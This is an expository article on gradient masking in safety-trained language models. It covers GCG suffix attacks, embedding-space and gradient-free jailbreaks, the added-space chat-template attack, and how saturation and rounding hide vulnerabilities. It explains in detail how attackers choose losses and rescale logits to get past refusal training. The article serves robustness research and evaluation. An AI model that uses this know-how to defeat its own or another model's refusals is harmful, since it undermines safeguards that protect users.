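# Gradient masking in safety-trained language models

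## Input gradients, safety training and attacks that use gradients

Gradient masking occurs when the derivatives of a machine-learning model's loss with respect to its input, called input gradients, are too small or misleading to guide an attack, even though nearby inputs would defeat the model. The idea comes from research on image classifiers. It is relevant to language models because developers fine-tune chat models to refuse harmful requests, or to ignore instructions that a third party has planted in a document, and researchers then test these safety-trained models with attacks that follow gradients. Masking tends to make these attacks fail, which can make a model seem more robust than it is.

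Vicuna-7B, an open chat model with seven billion parameters, refuses most harmful requests. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, gave it 100 of them and counted harmful answers to 3%. They then appended one space to the end of the chat template, the fixed text that wraps a user's message before the model reads it, and the share rose to 100%. (They counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as harmful; when they read 80 replies from the eight models in the study, they agreed with that rule on 74.)

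A derivative close to zero at the original prompt would, taken at face value, mean that no small change to the prompt matters much. It could still be true that adding one space reverses the outcome. Lin and colleagues show the effect of the space but report no gradient sizes. Their gradient-guided search for the most effective single token found only tokens that worked less well than the space, the best of them at 81%. They attribute this to an unstable loss and a search objective that covers too few kinds of harmful answer, not to a vanishing gradient.

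### From a prompt to a loss

A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. One can write a token as a one-hot vector: a list as long as the vocabulary, with a one at that token's place and zeros everywhere else. The model looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of continuous numbers, and all its later computation works on these vectors. At the end it produces logits, one raw score $z_j$ for every token that could come next, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

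$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The ratio between two of these probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. If one token begins a refusal and another begins a compliant answer, the logit margin is the refusal token's logit minus the compliant token's. A margin of 10 makes the refusal token about 22,000 times as likely as the compliant one.

A loss reduces the output to a single number. The refusal loss is the negative log-probability of the model's refusal, which an attacker tries to raise. The affirmative-target loss is the negative log-probability of a chosen compliant opening, which an attacker tries to lower. Raising the first doesn't always lower the second, because a model can give a harmful answer that contains neither the refusal nor the chosen opening. Most of Vicuna's answers after the added space may have been of this sort. Lin and colleagues found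 that the space pushes affected models towards starting a numbered list, since a lone space in their pre-training text usually comes before a number.

Language models learn to refuse in a late stage of training, typically through reinforcement learning from human feedback or direct preference optimisation. The first trains the model to produce answers that score well under a model of human preferences, while the second adjusts it directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate preference model. Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, describe the usual result as a minimal edit to the weights that elicits refusals on a curated set of unsafe prompts, and they cite earlier work in which 300 to 500 examples were enough to improve refusal rates. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) points out that the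 training examples are a finite sample of an infinite set of possible inputs. Training makes refusal likely on the prompts it covers, but it doesn't explicitly limit how sharply that likelihood can fall for nearby inputs.

### What an input gradient estimates

The input gradient is the derivative of a stated loss with respect to the input, which for a language model usually means the embeddings or the one-hot token choices. Write $x$ for the embeddings of a prompt, $L$ for the loss and $\delta$ for a change to the embeddings. Then

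$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \nabla_x L \cdot \delta .$$

To estimate the effect of swapping token $a$ for token $b$ at position $i$, one sets $\delta$ to the difference between their embeddings:

$$\Delta L \approx \nabla_{x_i} L \cdot (E_b - E_a).$$

Gradients are attractive to attackers because they save computation. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient at every position, which is enough to estimate the effect of every possible token swap without running the model separately for each one. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) uses the same shortcut for a purpose other than attacks, to work out how much each token contributes to a reward.

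It is still a straight-line estimate. If the gradient has length 0.001 and the two embeddings lie a distance of 1 apart, the estimated change cannot exceed 0.001, whatever the real change is, because the formula drops every term that involves curvature. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a method that searches for tokens which models handle abnormally, starts from the complaint that attacks overlook this: a first-order estimate is most accurate near the point where one computes it, and another token's embedding need not be near. So a gradient close to zero limits the loss only in some region around the prompt, and the gradient alone does not reveal how wide the region is. (One way for a gradient to get so small is saturation, in which a function such as softmax sits so near its limit that its output barely responds.)

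### How GCG uses the gradient

The best-known attack of this type is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It adds a suffix to the unchanged harmful request, then changes the suffix's tokens one at a time to lower the affirmative-target loss. Zou and colleagues chose an affirmative target because a model that has begun its reply by agreeing tends to go on to answer.

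Each round of GCG begins by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector at every suffix position. The gradient gives an estimate of how much each token in the vocabulary would change the loss at that position, and GCG keeps a shortlist of the most promising tokens for each position. It then draws a random batch of single-token replacements from the shortlists and runs the model on each one to get the exact loss. The suffix with the lowest exact loss is the starting point for the next round. GCG uses the gradient only to propose candidates and chooses between them by their exact loss, as *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) stresses, so an approximate gradient is good enough.

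*ADAPT* (2026) checked where the useful token replacements fell in GCG's gradient-based ranking. Within the shortlist they were spread almost evenly, whereas a perfect estimate would have put them at the top. When the experimenters drew candidates without using the gradient, the best-ranked tokens produced more than their share of improvements, but many improvements still came from tokens with unremarkable gradient rankings. The task was to find text that strongly activates a chosen internal feature of a model, so the result may not carry over in detail to refusals. It does suggest that the gradient is a poor guide to token swaps even where nobody suspects masking. According to GlitchMiner, GCG works anyway because its large batches make up for the errors.

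A failed GCG attack is weak evidence of masking, because the search may have failed for other reasons, such as a badly chosen target or too small a batch. A small gradient does not by itself disable the attack. GCG uses the gradient only to rank tokens, so dividing the whole gradient by a million leaves the shortlist unchanged. The ranking becomes worthless when the gradient's direction is wrong, or when its values are so small that the computer rounds them to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports exact zeros of this kind in image classifiers, which often put all their confidence in one class, and traces them to floating-point arithmetic.

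With the trial stage, the attack worked well against the models of its time. Zou and colleagues elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviours from Vicuna, and in a separate test that required an exact string, they succeeded in 88 of 100 cases. AutoPrompt, an earlier method that also shortlists and tests candidates but chooses a single token position in advance, succeeded in 25% of cases. Two methods that optimise a continuous stand-in for the tokens produced no exact matches.

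### Other attacks and the access they need

An embedding-space attack avoids the problem of discrete tokens. The attack in *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) freezes the model's weights, attaches extra vectors to the embedded request and moves them all at once, step by step, in the direction that lowers the affirmative-target loss. It uses only the sign of each gradient component, so here too the size of the gradient doesn't affect the step. The resulting vectors don't correspond to words, so nobody could type them into a chat window. The attacker must run the model on their own hardware, which restricts the method to models with public weights.

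Gradient-free attacks search using only outputs or scores. Some make random changes and keep those that help. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes AutoDAN as an evolutionary search over prompts that uses the likelihood of a harmful response as its fitness measure. A flat or misleading gradient does not affect this kind of search, but the search can still stall if the scores do not change from one candidate to the next.

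An attacker can also use gradients from a different model. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on small open models and tried them on commercial systems whose weights they could not see. They report success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude, all 2023 models.

| Attack | What it changes | Access to the target model |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Tokens in a suffix | Weights, to compute gradients |
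| Embedding-space | Continuous input vectors | Weights, and a way to feed in vectors directly |
| Gradient-free, with scores | Tokens or wording | Output probabilities |
| Gradient-free, with replies only | Tokens or wording | The replies |
| Transfer | Tokens chosen on another model | Ordinary use of the target; weights of the other model |

An attacker has white-box access if they have the model's architecture and weights, and black-box access if they can only send inputs and read outputs. Anything in between is called grey-box access. The added-space attack is grey-box because Lin and colleagues assumed an attacker who can edit the chat template but cannot see the weights.

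### Three meanings of "small perturbation"

The claim that a small change flips a refusal can refer to any of three different operations, and evidence about one is not necessarily evidence about another.

In the mathematical sense, inherited from work on images, a perturbation is small when it moves the input a short distance, for a language model a short distance in embedding space. An input gradient is informative about exactly this kind of change, provided the distance is short enough. Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, build a theory on this picture. They represent a jailbreak as a continuous path $X(\eta)$ from the embeddings of a harmful prompt to those of its successful variant, and write the total shift in the model's behaviour as

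$$\Delta = \int_{\eta_0}^{\eta_\star} P\, J(X(\eta))\, X'(\eta)\, d\eta ,$$

where $J$ is the derivative of a late internal state with respect to the input and $P$ keeps only the part of that state which bears on answering or refusing. Under assumptions about how the model represents harmfulness, they prove that directions from refusal towards answering are hard to eliminate without harm to ordinary usefulness. The integral also helps with the puzzle of the added space. A gradient at the original prompt describes only the first point of the path, and a sum can be large although its first term is almost nothing.

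In everyday terms, a perturbation is small when it changes only one token or a few, as the space character added to Vicuna's input does. In embedding space, though, a new token is an extra vector, and swapping one token for another is a discrete jump. Attacks made directly in embedding space are not necessarily small either. Schwinn and colleagues put no limit on how far their vectors may move, so their results show that a model's refusals can be overridden but give little evidence about whether a nearby input would do it.

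The third sense involves changing the network's activations, the intermediate numbers inside it, instead of the input. Shahani and Scheutz added random noise with an average of zero to the activations at every layer while the model was answering. Harmful outputs rose by up to 27%, as judged by Llama Guard 2, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Qwen2.5 was an exception, going straight from coherent refusals to empty or garbled text as the noise grew. Random noise tests a typical direction of change, which can have far less effect than the worst direction. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) found that, inside the network, the loss curved much more sharply along a gradient direction than along a random one. Neither experiment measured the gradient at the input, and ordinary chatbot users cannot make these internal changes.

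### Masking and genuine robustness

The term "gradient masking" goes back to *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which applied it to defences that leave a model without useful gradients. One example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar stored example and so has no useful gradient for an attack to follow. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) coined "obfuscated gradients" for the narrower case in which a defence masks gradients by design. Masking can also be unintentional, as *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) notes. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues for treating masking as a matter of degree.

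A small gradient is not enough to establish gradient masking. A robust model, meaning one that keeps refusing under every change up to some stated size, may also have small gradients, because no nearby input makes it comply. When gradients are masked, such inputs do exist, but the gradients don't lead to them. The 2016 paper gives an example from adversarial training, in which a model trains on attacks generated against it. A classifier trained on perturbations of size 0.15 seemed fairly safe against attacks of size 0.3 built from its own gradients, which succeeded 10% of the time, but attacks of the same size built on a substitute model succeeded 39% of the time. After training at size 0.3, the two rates fell to 0.9% and 1.3%. This looks like real robustness, but only up to a point, since attacks of size 0.4 built from the classifier's own gradients succeeded 30% of the time.

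Anyone who claims that a language model's gradients are masked has to specify the loss, the kind of perturbation and the judge of harm. By that standard, the harmful output Vicuna gives when a space is appended does not prove that its gradients are masked. The gradient-guided search found a token that worked 81% of the time, so the gradients were of some use. Resisting the space does not show that a model resists other attacks either, since Llama-2 refused every request with the space appended but still produced objectionable content when given the suffixes of Zou and colleagues.

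Gradient masking in this sense can be confused with work in other fields. In privacy research, defenders alter training data or gradients so that nobody can reconstruct private text from the gradients. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) addresses this problem, not jailbreaks. Engineers also mask gradients on purpose during training to control which parts of a network learn from which data, as in gradient routing, a 2024 technique that *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) cites.

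Both of these uses concern gradients with respect to the weights, and so does most writing on "vanishing gradients" in language models. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), for instance, discusses reinforcement learning that stalls because the signal for updating the weights fades when a model's attempts all earn similar rewards. Adversarial training involves both quantities, and its formula keeps them apart:

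$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta} \; \ell(x+\delta;\, y;\, F_\theta) \Big]$$

Gradient masking is a failure of the inner step of adversarial training, which searches for the change $\delta$ that most degrades the model $F_\theta$, usually by following the input gradient. The outer step adjusts the weights $\theta$ by following the weight gradient.

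## How a gradient can be near zero when the output is about to flip

By the chain rule, an input gradient is the product of how steeply the loss changes with the logits and how steeply the logits change with the input, so it is close to zero if either factor is. An attacker can often get around a flat loss by choosing a different one, but no choice of loss helps if the logits barely change with the input.

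### The softmax and the choice of loss

Take the refusal loss on a single token $r$, the one that begins the refusal. Putting the softmax formula into $-\log p_r$ gives

$$L_{\text{ref}} = -\log p_r = -z_r + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

To differentiate this with respect to a logit $z_j$, note that the term $-z_r$ contributes $-1$ if $j$ is the refusal token and nothing otherwise, while the logarithm contributes $e^{z_j}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$, which is just $p_j$. In vector form,

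$$\nabla_z L_{\text{ref}} = p - e_r ,$$

where $e_r$ is the one-hot vector of the refusal token. When refusal is nearly certain, $p$ is itself almost equal to $e_r$, and the difference is almost nothing.

The affirmative-target loss has the same form with a compliant token $t$ in place of $r$, so its gradient with respect to the logits is $p - e_t$. While the model refuses, $p$ has nearly all its weight on $r$ and almost none on $t$, so the gradient has an entry close to 1 at $r$ and an entry close to −1 at $t$. The gradient vanishes only as $p_t$ approaches 1, when the attack has already worked.

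Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, with a logit of 12 for refusal and 0 for compliance. The compliant token has probability $1/(1+e^{12})$, or about $6.1 \times 10^{-6}$. The refusal-loss gradient is about $(-6.1 \times 10^{-6},\ 6.1 \times 10^{-6})$, with a length of about $8.7 \times 10^{-6}$. The affirmative-target gradient is nearly $(1, -1)$, with a length of about 1.41. The second gradient is about 163,000 times as long as the first, even though the model and prompt are the same.

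Anyone who claims that a model's gradients are near zero therefore has to say which loss they mean. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020) makes the same comparison for image classifiers, where the loss $-\log p$ of a chosen class is called cross-entropy. The terms of the gradient cancel if the classifier is confident of the attacker's target class, but a difference between two logit gradients remains if it is confident of some other class. *CE-based white-box adversarial attacks will not work using super-fitting* (2022) nevertheless proposes a vanishing cross-entropy gradient as a defence. The method pushes the logits of the wrong classes so low that their exponentials round to zero, which makes the loss constant. That may stop an attacker who tries to raise the cross-entropy of the right class, but not one who targets the difference between two logits, which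 still varies with the input.

Back in the two-token case, with $m$ for the logit margin and $p_c$ for the probability of the compliant token,

$$\nabla_x L_{\text{ref}} = -p_c\, \nabla_x m, \qquad \nabla_x L_{\text{aff}} = p_r\, \nabla_x m ,$$

so climbing the refusal loss and descending the affirmative-target loss mean moving in exactly the same direction. GCG and other attacks that ignore a gradient's length would get the same answer from both, if the computer did its sums exactly.

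The flatness is an ordinary by-product of training. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) computes the gradient of the cross-entropy loss on the first token of a refusal with respect to the last layer's activations. It conjectures that training updates driven by this gradient help create the direction in activation space that separates refusing from answering. The gradient contains the factor $p - e_r$, the difference between the model's token probabilities and the one-hot target, so it shrinks as refusal becomes more likely. We would therefore expect a flat refusal loss in a model that has learned to refuse a prompt, whether or not the model is robust around that prompt.

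### Underflow and rounding

In practice, a very small gradient can round to exactly zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show how easily this distorts a robustness test. Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by a constant greater than 1 changes none of its decisions, but it pushes the top probability towards 1. They attacked an image classifier with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps along the gradient while keeping the image within a permitted distance of the original. With the logits unchanged, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of the classifier's robustness.

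Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, report accuracy figures for a classifier from the same defence. It labelled 81.3% of images correctly without an attack and 79.1% under a PGD attack on the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which looks like near-perfect robustness. When they rescaled the logits inside the loss, the same kind of attack reduced accuracy to 40.1%.

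Underflow is the rounding of a very small number to zero. Yu and colleagues calculate that $e^{-\lambda}$ underflows once $\lambda$ exceeds about 16.6 in 16-bit arithmetic, 103.3 in 32-bit and 744.4 in 64-bit. The margin of 12 in the two-token example is below all three thresholds. Multiplying both logits by ten raises the margin to 120. The compliant token's probability and the refusal-loss gradient are then both zero in 32-bit arithmetic, although the same token still has the higher logit.

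*Busting the Paper Ballot* describes a classifier that decides whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. One image produced logits of 49.2 and −48.6. The smaller probability should be about $3 \times 10^{-43}$, but the calculation returned zero, so the predicted probabilities matched the label exactly and the gradient of the cross-entropy was zero. (A 32-bit format can just about represent a number that small, with reduced precision, but some hardware rounds it to zero.) A similar-looking image with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 gave a tiny but usable gradient. For one network, which had no defence and was not designed to mask its gradients, all 1,000 test images had an all-zero gradient at the first step of the attack. Even when the attacker could change every pixel to any value, an attack on the cross-entropy left that network's accuracy at 100%, while an attack on the difference between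 the logits reduced it to zero.

Rounding distorts the gradient well before underflow. Just below 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, so a refusal probability rounds to exactly 1 once the margin passes roughly 17.3. The refusal token's entry in $p - e_r$ is then zero, while the compliant token's entry is still slightly positive. As a result, the gradient favours changes that raise the compliant logit but omits their effect on the refusal logit. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, any probability above about 99.8% rounds to 1. Software commonly switches to 32 bits for the softmax and the loss, which avoids the most severe rounding.

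To fix this, Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the logits by a factor $c$, chosen anew at each step. For an attack that raises the loss of the current top answer, they try to maximize $c(1-p^{(c)})$, where $p^{(c)}$ is the top probability after scaling. If $c$ is too large, the softmax saturates, and if it is too small, the gradient shrinks in proportion. In the two-token example, the best $c$ reduces the margin from 12 to about 1.28 and makes the refusal-loss gradient about 3,800 times as large.

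For an attack that aims at a chosen target, the corresponding factor in their analysis is the top probability minus the target's probability. This is already close to 1 when the model confidently refuses. GCG and the embedding-space attack of Schwinn and colleagues both lower an affirmative-target loss, so saturation at the output should barely affect them. If they fail on a model that is very sure of its refusals, the explanation probably lies elsewhere. (Yu and colleagues ran experiments only on attacks without a target, and only on images, so this part rests on the algebra.)

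### A saturated gate inside the model

The softmax cannot produce a sudden flip by itself. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that a change to the logits changes the probabilities by at most half as much. So if a small change in the input takes the probability of refusal from near 1 to near 0, the logits must have changed a lot, and the steepness must come from earlier in the network.

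The near-zero gradient could come from a gate, a component that passes or blocks a signal depending on some other value. The sigmoid function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, a standard example, is close to 0 for very negative $u$, close to 1 for very positive $u$, and steep only in between. Attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others, come from a softmax and can saturate in a similar way. By the softmax derivative formula that Nair uses, the derivative of a weight $s$ with respect to its own score is $s(1-s)$, which is at most 1/4 and nearly zero when $s$ is close to 0 or 1.

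Let $d$ be the distance moved from the original prompt along some direction in embedding space, and suppose the logit margin is

$$m(d) = 12 - 20\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{d-0.3}{0.02}\right).$$

At the start the gate is shut and the margin is 12. Past $d = 0.3$ it opens and subtracts 20.

| Distance $d$ | Logit margin | Slope of the margin | Probability of the compliant token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | −0.00031 | 0.0006% |
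| 0.2 | 11.87 | −6.6 | 0.0007% |
| 0.25 | 10.48 | −70 | 0.003% |
| 0.3 | 2.00 | −250 | 12% |
| 0.35 | −6.48 | −70 | 99.8% |
| 0.4 | −7.87 | −6.6 | 99.96% |

The slope at the original prompt is about $-3.1 \times 10^{-4}$, so a straight-line estimate predicts that moving to $d = 0.4$ will lower the margin by 0.00012. The margin actually falls by almost 20, to about −7.9, and the output flips at $d \approx 0.308$.

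Changing the loss does not help here. The affirmative-target loss still responds strongly to the logits, but the logits hardly respond to the input, so the loss's slope along $d$ is only about $-3.1 \times 10^{-4}$. The refusal loss has an even smaller slope, roughly $2 \times 10^{-9}$, because it also hardly responds to the logits. An attacker who skips the softmax and optimizes the logit margin directly gets the same slope of $-3.1 \times 10^{-4}$.

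Estimating the slope by trial does not help either if the step is very small. Moving by 0.001 and dividing the change in the margin by 0.001 gives $-3.1 \times 10^{-4}$ again, which is correct but does not help the attacker find the drop. In 32-bit arithmetic, the measured change may well be zero, because the margin changes by only about $3 \times 10^{-7}$, less than the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 12. A step of 0.4 would reveal the drop if the attacker happened to take it in the right direction.

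A similar case occurred in a small image classifier. *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* (2017) examined a network of heavily saturated sigmoids that had appeared robust to gradient attacks. For 97.9% of the images, every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was exactly zero. The success of a one-step gradient attack fell as the number of zero entries rose. The network was still easy to attack with a simple trick that made the gradient estimates more stable.

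The gate example is invented. It proves that the gradient can be near zero under every loss considered here even when a flip is close by, but not that safety training produces such gates or that real models flip for this reason. Chen and colleagues provide some evidence on how abruptly real models change. They paired prompts that the model refused with jailbreak versions that it answered, then moved in a straight line from the embeddings of each refused prompt to those of its jailbreak version. In many cases, a judge model counted the output as a successful jailbreak within the first 5% of the way. This is consistent with a steep change near the starting point, though they selected only pairs whose jailbreak worked. They also found that the derivative of their refuse-or-answer signal was not zero at harmful prompts padded with blank positions. This is evidence against a perfectly flat start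 in those models, but it doesn't show whether a linear estimate would have predicted the flip.

### What slopes and curvature rule out

However flat a function is at one point, it cannot fall a long way over a short distance without being steep somewhere. The mean value theorem makes this exact. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, write it for a logit margin $g$ as

$$g(x_0+\delta) = g(x_0) + \nabla g(x_0 + s\delta)\cdot\delta \quad \text{for some } s \in [0,1].$$

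In the gate example, the margin falls by 19.87 over a distance of 0.4, so its average slope is about −49.7. The slope must equal that average somewhere in between. It does so twice, at $d \approx 0.242$ and $d \approx 0.358$. Both points are well away from the original prompt, where the slope is about 160,000 times smaller in magnitude.

The theorem also guarantees that if the slope is nowhere steeper than $L$ within some region, no change that stays inside the region and is shorter than $g(x_0)/L$ can flip the output. The steepest slope in the example is 250, so the model is certain to keep refusing after any change shorter than $12/250 = 0.048$. Mistaking the slope at the original prompt for the steepest slope would give a safe distance of $12/0.00031$, or about 39,000, even though the output flips at 0.308.

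A limit on curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes, gives a second guarantee. Weng and colleagues show that if the curvature never exceeds $a$ and the gradient at $x_0$ has length $b$, then

$$g(x_0+\delta) \ge g(x_0) - b\,\|\delta\| - \tfrac{1}{2}a\,\|\delta\|^2 .$$

A model with a small gradient is safe within a neighbourhood if the curvature is also gentle throughout it, because with $b$ close to zero the margin can fall by at most about $\tfrac{1}{2}a\|\delta\|^2$. The gate has a maximum curvature of about 4,800, which guarantees refusal up to a distance of 0.071. That is better than the 0.048 obtained from the slope, but less than a quarter of the distance to the flip. By the same inequality, a fall of 19.87 within 0.4 from an almost flat start requires a curvature of at least 248 somewhere along the path.

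Measuring curvature at the original prompt is not enough to predict the flip. The curvature there is only about 0.015, because the gate's saturation makes the second derivative small as well as the first. Including this curvature in the estimate raises the predicted fall at $d = 0.4$ from 0.00012 to 0.0013.

Both guarantees require the largest slope or curvature over a whole region, which nobody can calculate exactly for a large network. CLEVER, the method that Weng and colleagues extend, estimates it by sampling random points nearby and fitting a statistical distribution to the largest values, so the result is not a proof. On a seven-layer image classifier, with the least likely class as the target, the estimated safe distance averaged 0.057 using slopes and 0.051 using curvature, while the changes found by a strong attack averaged 0.310.

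Weng and colleagues argue that sampling many perturbed inputs makes the method likely to escape a region where the gradient is masked. This seems optimistic for a narrow gate in a high-dimensional space. An embedding in a seven-billion-parameter model typically has 4,096 numbers. A random move of length 0.4 in that many dimensions covers only about 0.006 along any one direction, so the gate would stay shut for nearly every sample.

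The mean value theorem does not apply to a function with jumps. Ian Goodfellow, one of the first researchers to study adversarial examples, gave the example of a staircase function, which is flat everywhere except at its steps. Weng and colleagues reply that anyone who can inspect the network can calculate the gradient as though the staircase passed its input through unchanged. When they added a staircase function to an image classifier, the estimated safe distance did not grow, so the masking had not misled them. This method requires knowing which component is flat, which is easy when a defender has added it but much harder when it has emerged from training.

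### Gradients that mislead without being small

Masking does not require a small gradient. Among the causes of what Athalye and colleagues call shattered gradients are networks in which every operation is differentiable, but following the gradient does not increase the loss overall. (They reserve the name for gradients that are missing or incorrect, including those spoiled by numerical instability. Their other two forms are stochastic gradients, which vary because the defence is random, and vanishing or exploding gradients, which arise in very deep computations.)

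Refusals offer a simple way for this to happen. Suppose a model begins its reply with "I" 60% of the time and with "Sorry" almost all the rest of the time, both leading to a refusal, while a compliant opening has a probability of 0.00001. An attacker who raises the loss on "I" gets the logit gradient

$$p - e_{\text{I}} \approx (-0.4,\ 0.4,\ 0.00001).$$

This gradient is large but useless, because it gives "Sorry" 40,000 times the weight of compliance, and following it replaces one refusal with another. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* argues that varied refusal openings can weaken attacks that delete a single refusal direction from a model's activations. As a side effect, such training might make a model harder to assess with a refusal loss that covers only one opening. An affirmative target avoids this problem, as does a loss that adds up the probabilities of all the common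 refusals.

A gate can also make the gradient point in a misleading direction. Suppose the earlier example has a second direction $u$, along which the margin falls at a constant rate of 0.01 per unit of distance. The slope along $u$ is about 33 times the slope along $d$, so the gradient points almost entirely along $u$. A step of length 0.4 along $u$ lowers the margin by only 0.004, while a step of the same length along $d$ would have flipped the output.

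In this setting, an attack that uses only the signs of the gradient would succeed because it moves equally far along both axes, but this works only because the axes happen to line up with $d$ and $u$. If the axes were rotated by 45 degrees, so that each was an equal mixture of $d$ and $u$, the two signs would combine into a step purely along $u$. There is no reason to expect a gate in a real embedding to line up with a single axis. If only the useful part of a gradient has shrunk, the rest determines the attack's direction, even when the attack ignores the gradient's length. GCG's shortlist of tokens has the same weakness, in addition to the mismatch between gradients and whole-token replacements.

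### Greedy decoding

Under greedy decoding, a language model always picks the token with the highest logit. The choice between refusing and complying depends only on the sign of the margin between the two tokens' logits, so the text is a step function of the logits. At a margin of 0.01, the refusal token has a probability of 50.25% and the model refuses, while at −0.01 it has a probability of 49.75% and the model complies. Every later token depends on that choice, so a negligible difference in logits can lead to an entirely different reply. When two tokens are nearly tied, even the order in which a graphics processor adds numbers could change which one the model picks.

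Greedy decoding also hides progress from an attacker who sees only the replies. In the gate example, the margin has fallen from 12 to 2 by the time $d$ reaches 0.3, but the greedy reply still begins the same way. Sampling the first token according to its probability would produce the compliant one 12% of the time, up from about one time in 163,000.

The softmax can't be saturated at a token where refusal and compliance are nearly tied. When they are evenly matched, the gradient of the refusal loss with respect to the logits has a length of about 0.7, far from zero. But a saturated softmax and a near tie can occur at different tokens in the same reply. Suppose a model is certain to begin with "I", and "can't" is only slightly more likely than "can" as the next word. A refusal loss calculated on the first token alone has a gradient close to zero, but a tiny change in the logits would turn the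 refusal into an offer to help. If the loss also includes the second token, its gradient with respect to the logits is large again.

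## What controlled studies of image classifiers established

Most of what researchers know about gradient masking comes from image classifiers, which are easier to study than language models. Pixel values are nearly continuous, so an attacker can change an image very slightly and still have a valid input. Experimenters can set a perturbation budget, which limits how far the attacker may move from the original image. A common budget lets each pixel change by 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of its 256 brightness levels. Since a classifier gives one label per image, experimenters can check automatically whether an attack has worked. Many of the experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles.

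### Defensive distillation

Attackers find harmful changes by following gradients, so Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, tried to train networks whose gradients were small. Their method, defensive distillation, divides the logits by a number $T$, called the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

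The researchers trained one network at a high temperature and recorded the probabilities it gave for every training image. They trained a second network of the same design, at the same temperature, to reproduce those probabilities. They then set the temperature back to 1 and used the second network as the classifier.

To test it, they took 100 images from each dataset and tried to make the network assign each image to each of the nine other classes by changing at most 112 of the image's values. Distillation at a temperature of 100 reduced the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. The gradients almost disappeared, with an average size below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the undistilled network.

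Papernot and colleagues explained this by differentiating the probabilities with respect to the input, which gives an expression that shrinks as $T$ grows. The derivation holds the logits fixed, but training changes them. To be as confident at a temperature of 100 as an ordinary network is at 1, a network needs logits 100 times as large, so a margin of 5 between two classes becomes 500. When the temperature returns to 1, the losing class has a probability of $e^{-500}$, or about $10^{-217}$, which rounds to zero in the 32-bit arithmetic they used. The softmax is then saturated, although the classifier makes the same decisions as before.

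Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, identified the enlarged logits as the reason attacks failed. They shrank the logits inside the attack, made two other minor changes, and got the distilled network to assign 96.4% of MNIST images to a class of their choice by altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. A month later, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they presented three new attacks that work on the logits instead of the softmax output and succeeded every time on both distilled and undistilled networks.

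In the same month as the first of these papers, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that distillation also stopped the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that moves every pixel up or down by a fixed amount, depending on the sign of its gradient. The two results are compatible, because testing a second attack adds little if it depends on the same vanished gradient as the first.

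*Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) argues that Carlini and Wagner's method was more elaborate than it needed to be. A version of FGSM that aims at a chosen class also gets past distillation, and the paper credits this to the aiming. That can't be the whole explanation, because the attack in the 2015 tests also aimed at chosen classes. It used the derivatives of the probabilities themselves, though, and for a target class $t$ these are

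$$\nabla_x p_t = p_t \Big( \nabla_x z_t - \sum_k p_k \nabla_x z_k \Big).$$

The derivative of $p_t$ contains the factor $p_t$, which is almost zero when the classifier assigns nearly all the probability to another class. The derivative of $\log p_t$ does not contain this factor, which is also why an affirmative-target loss still has a usable gradient when a language model is very likely to refuse.

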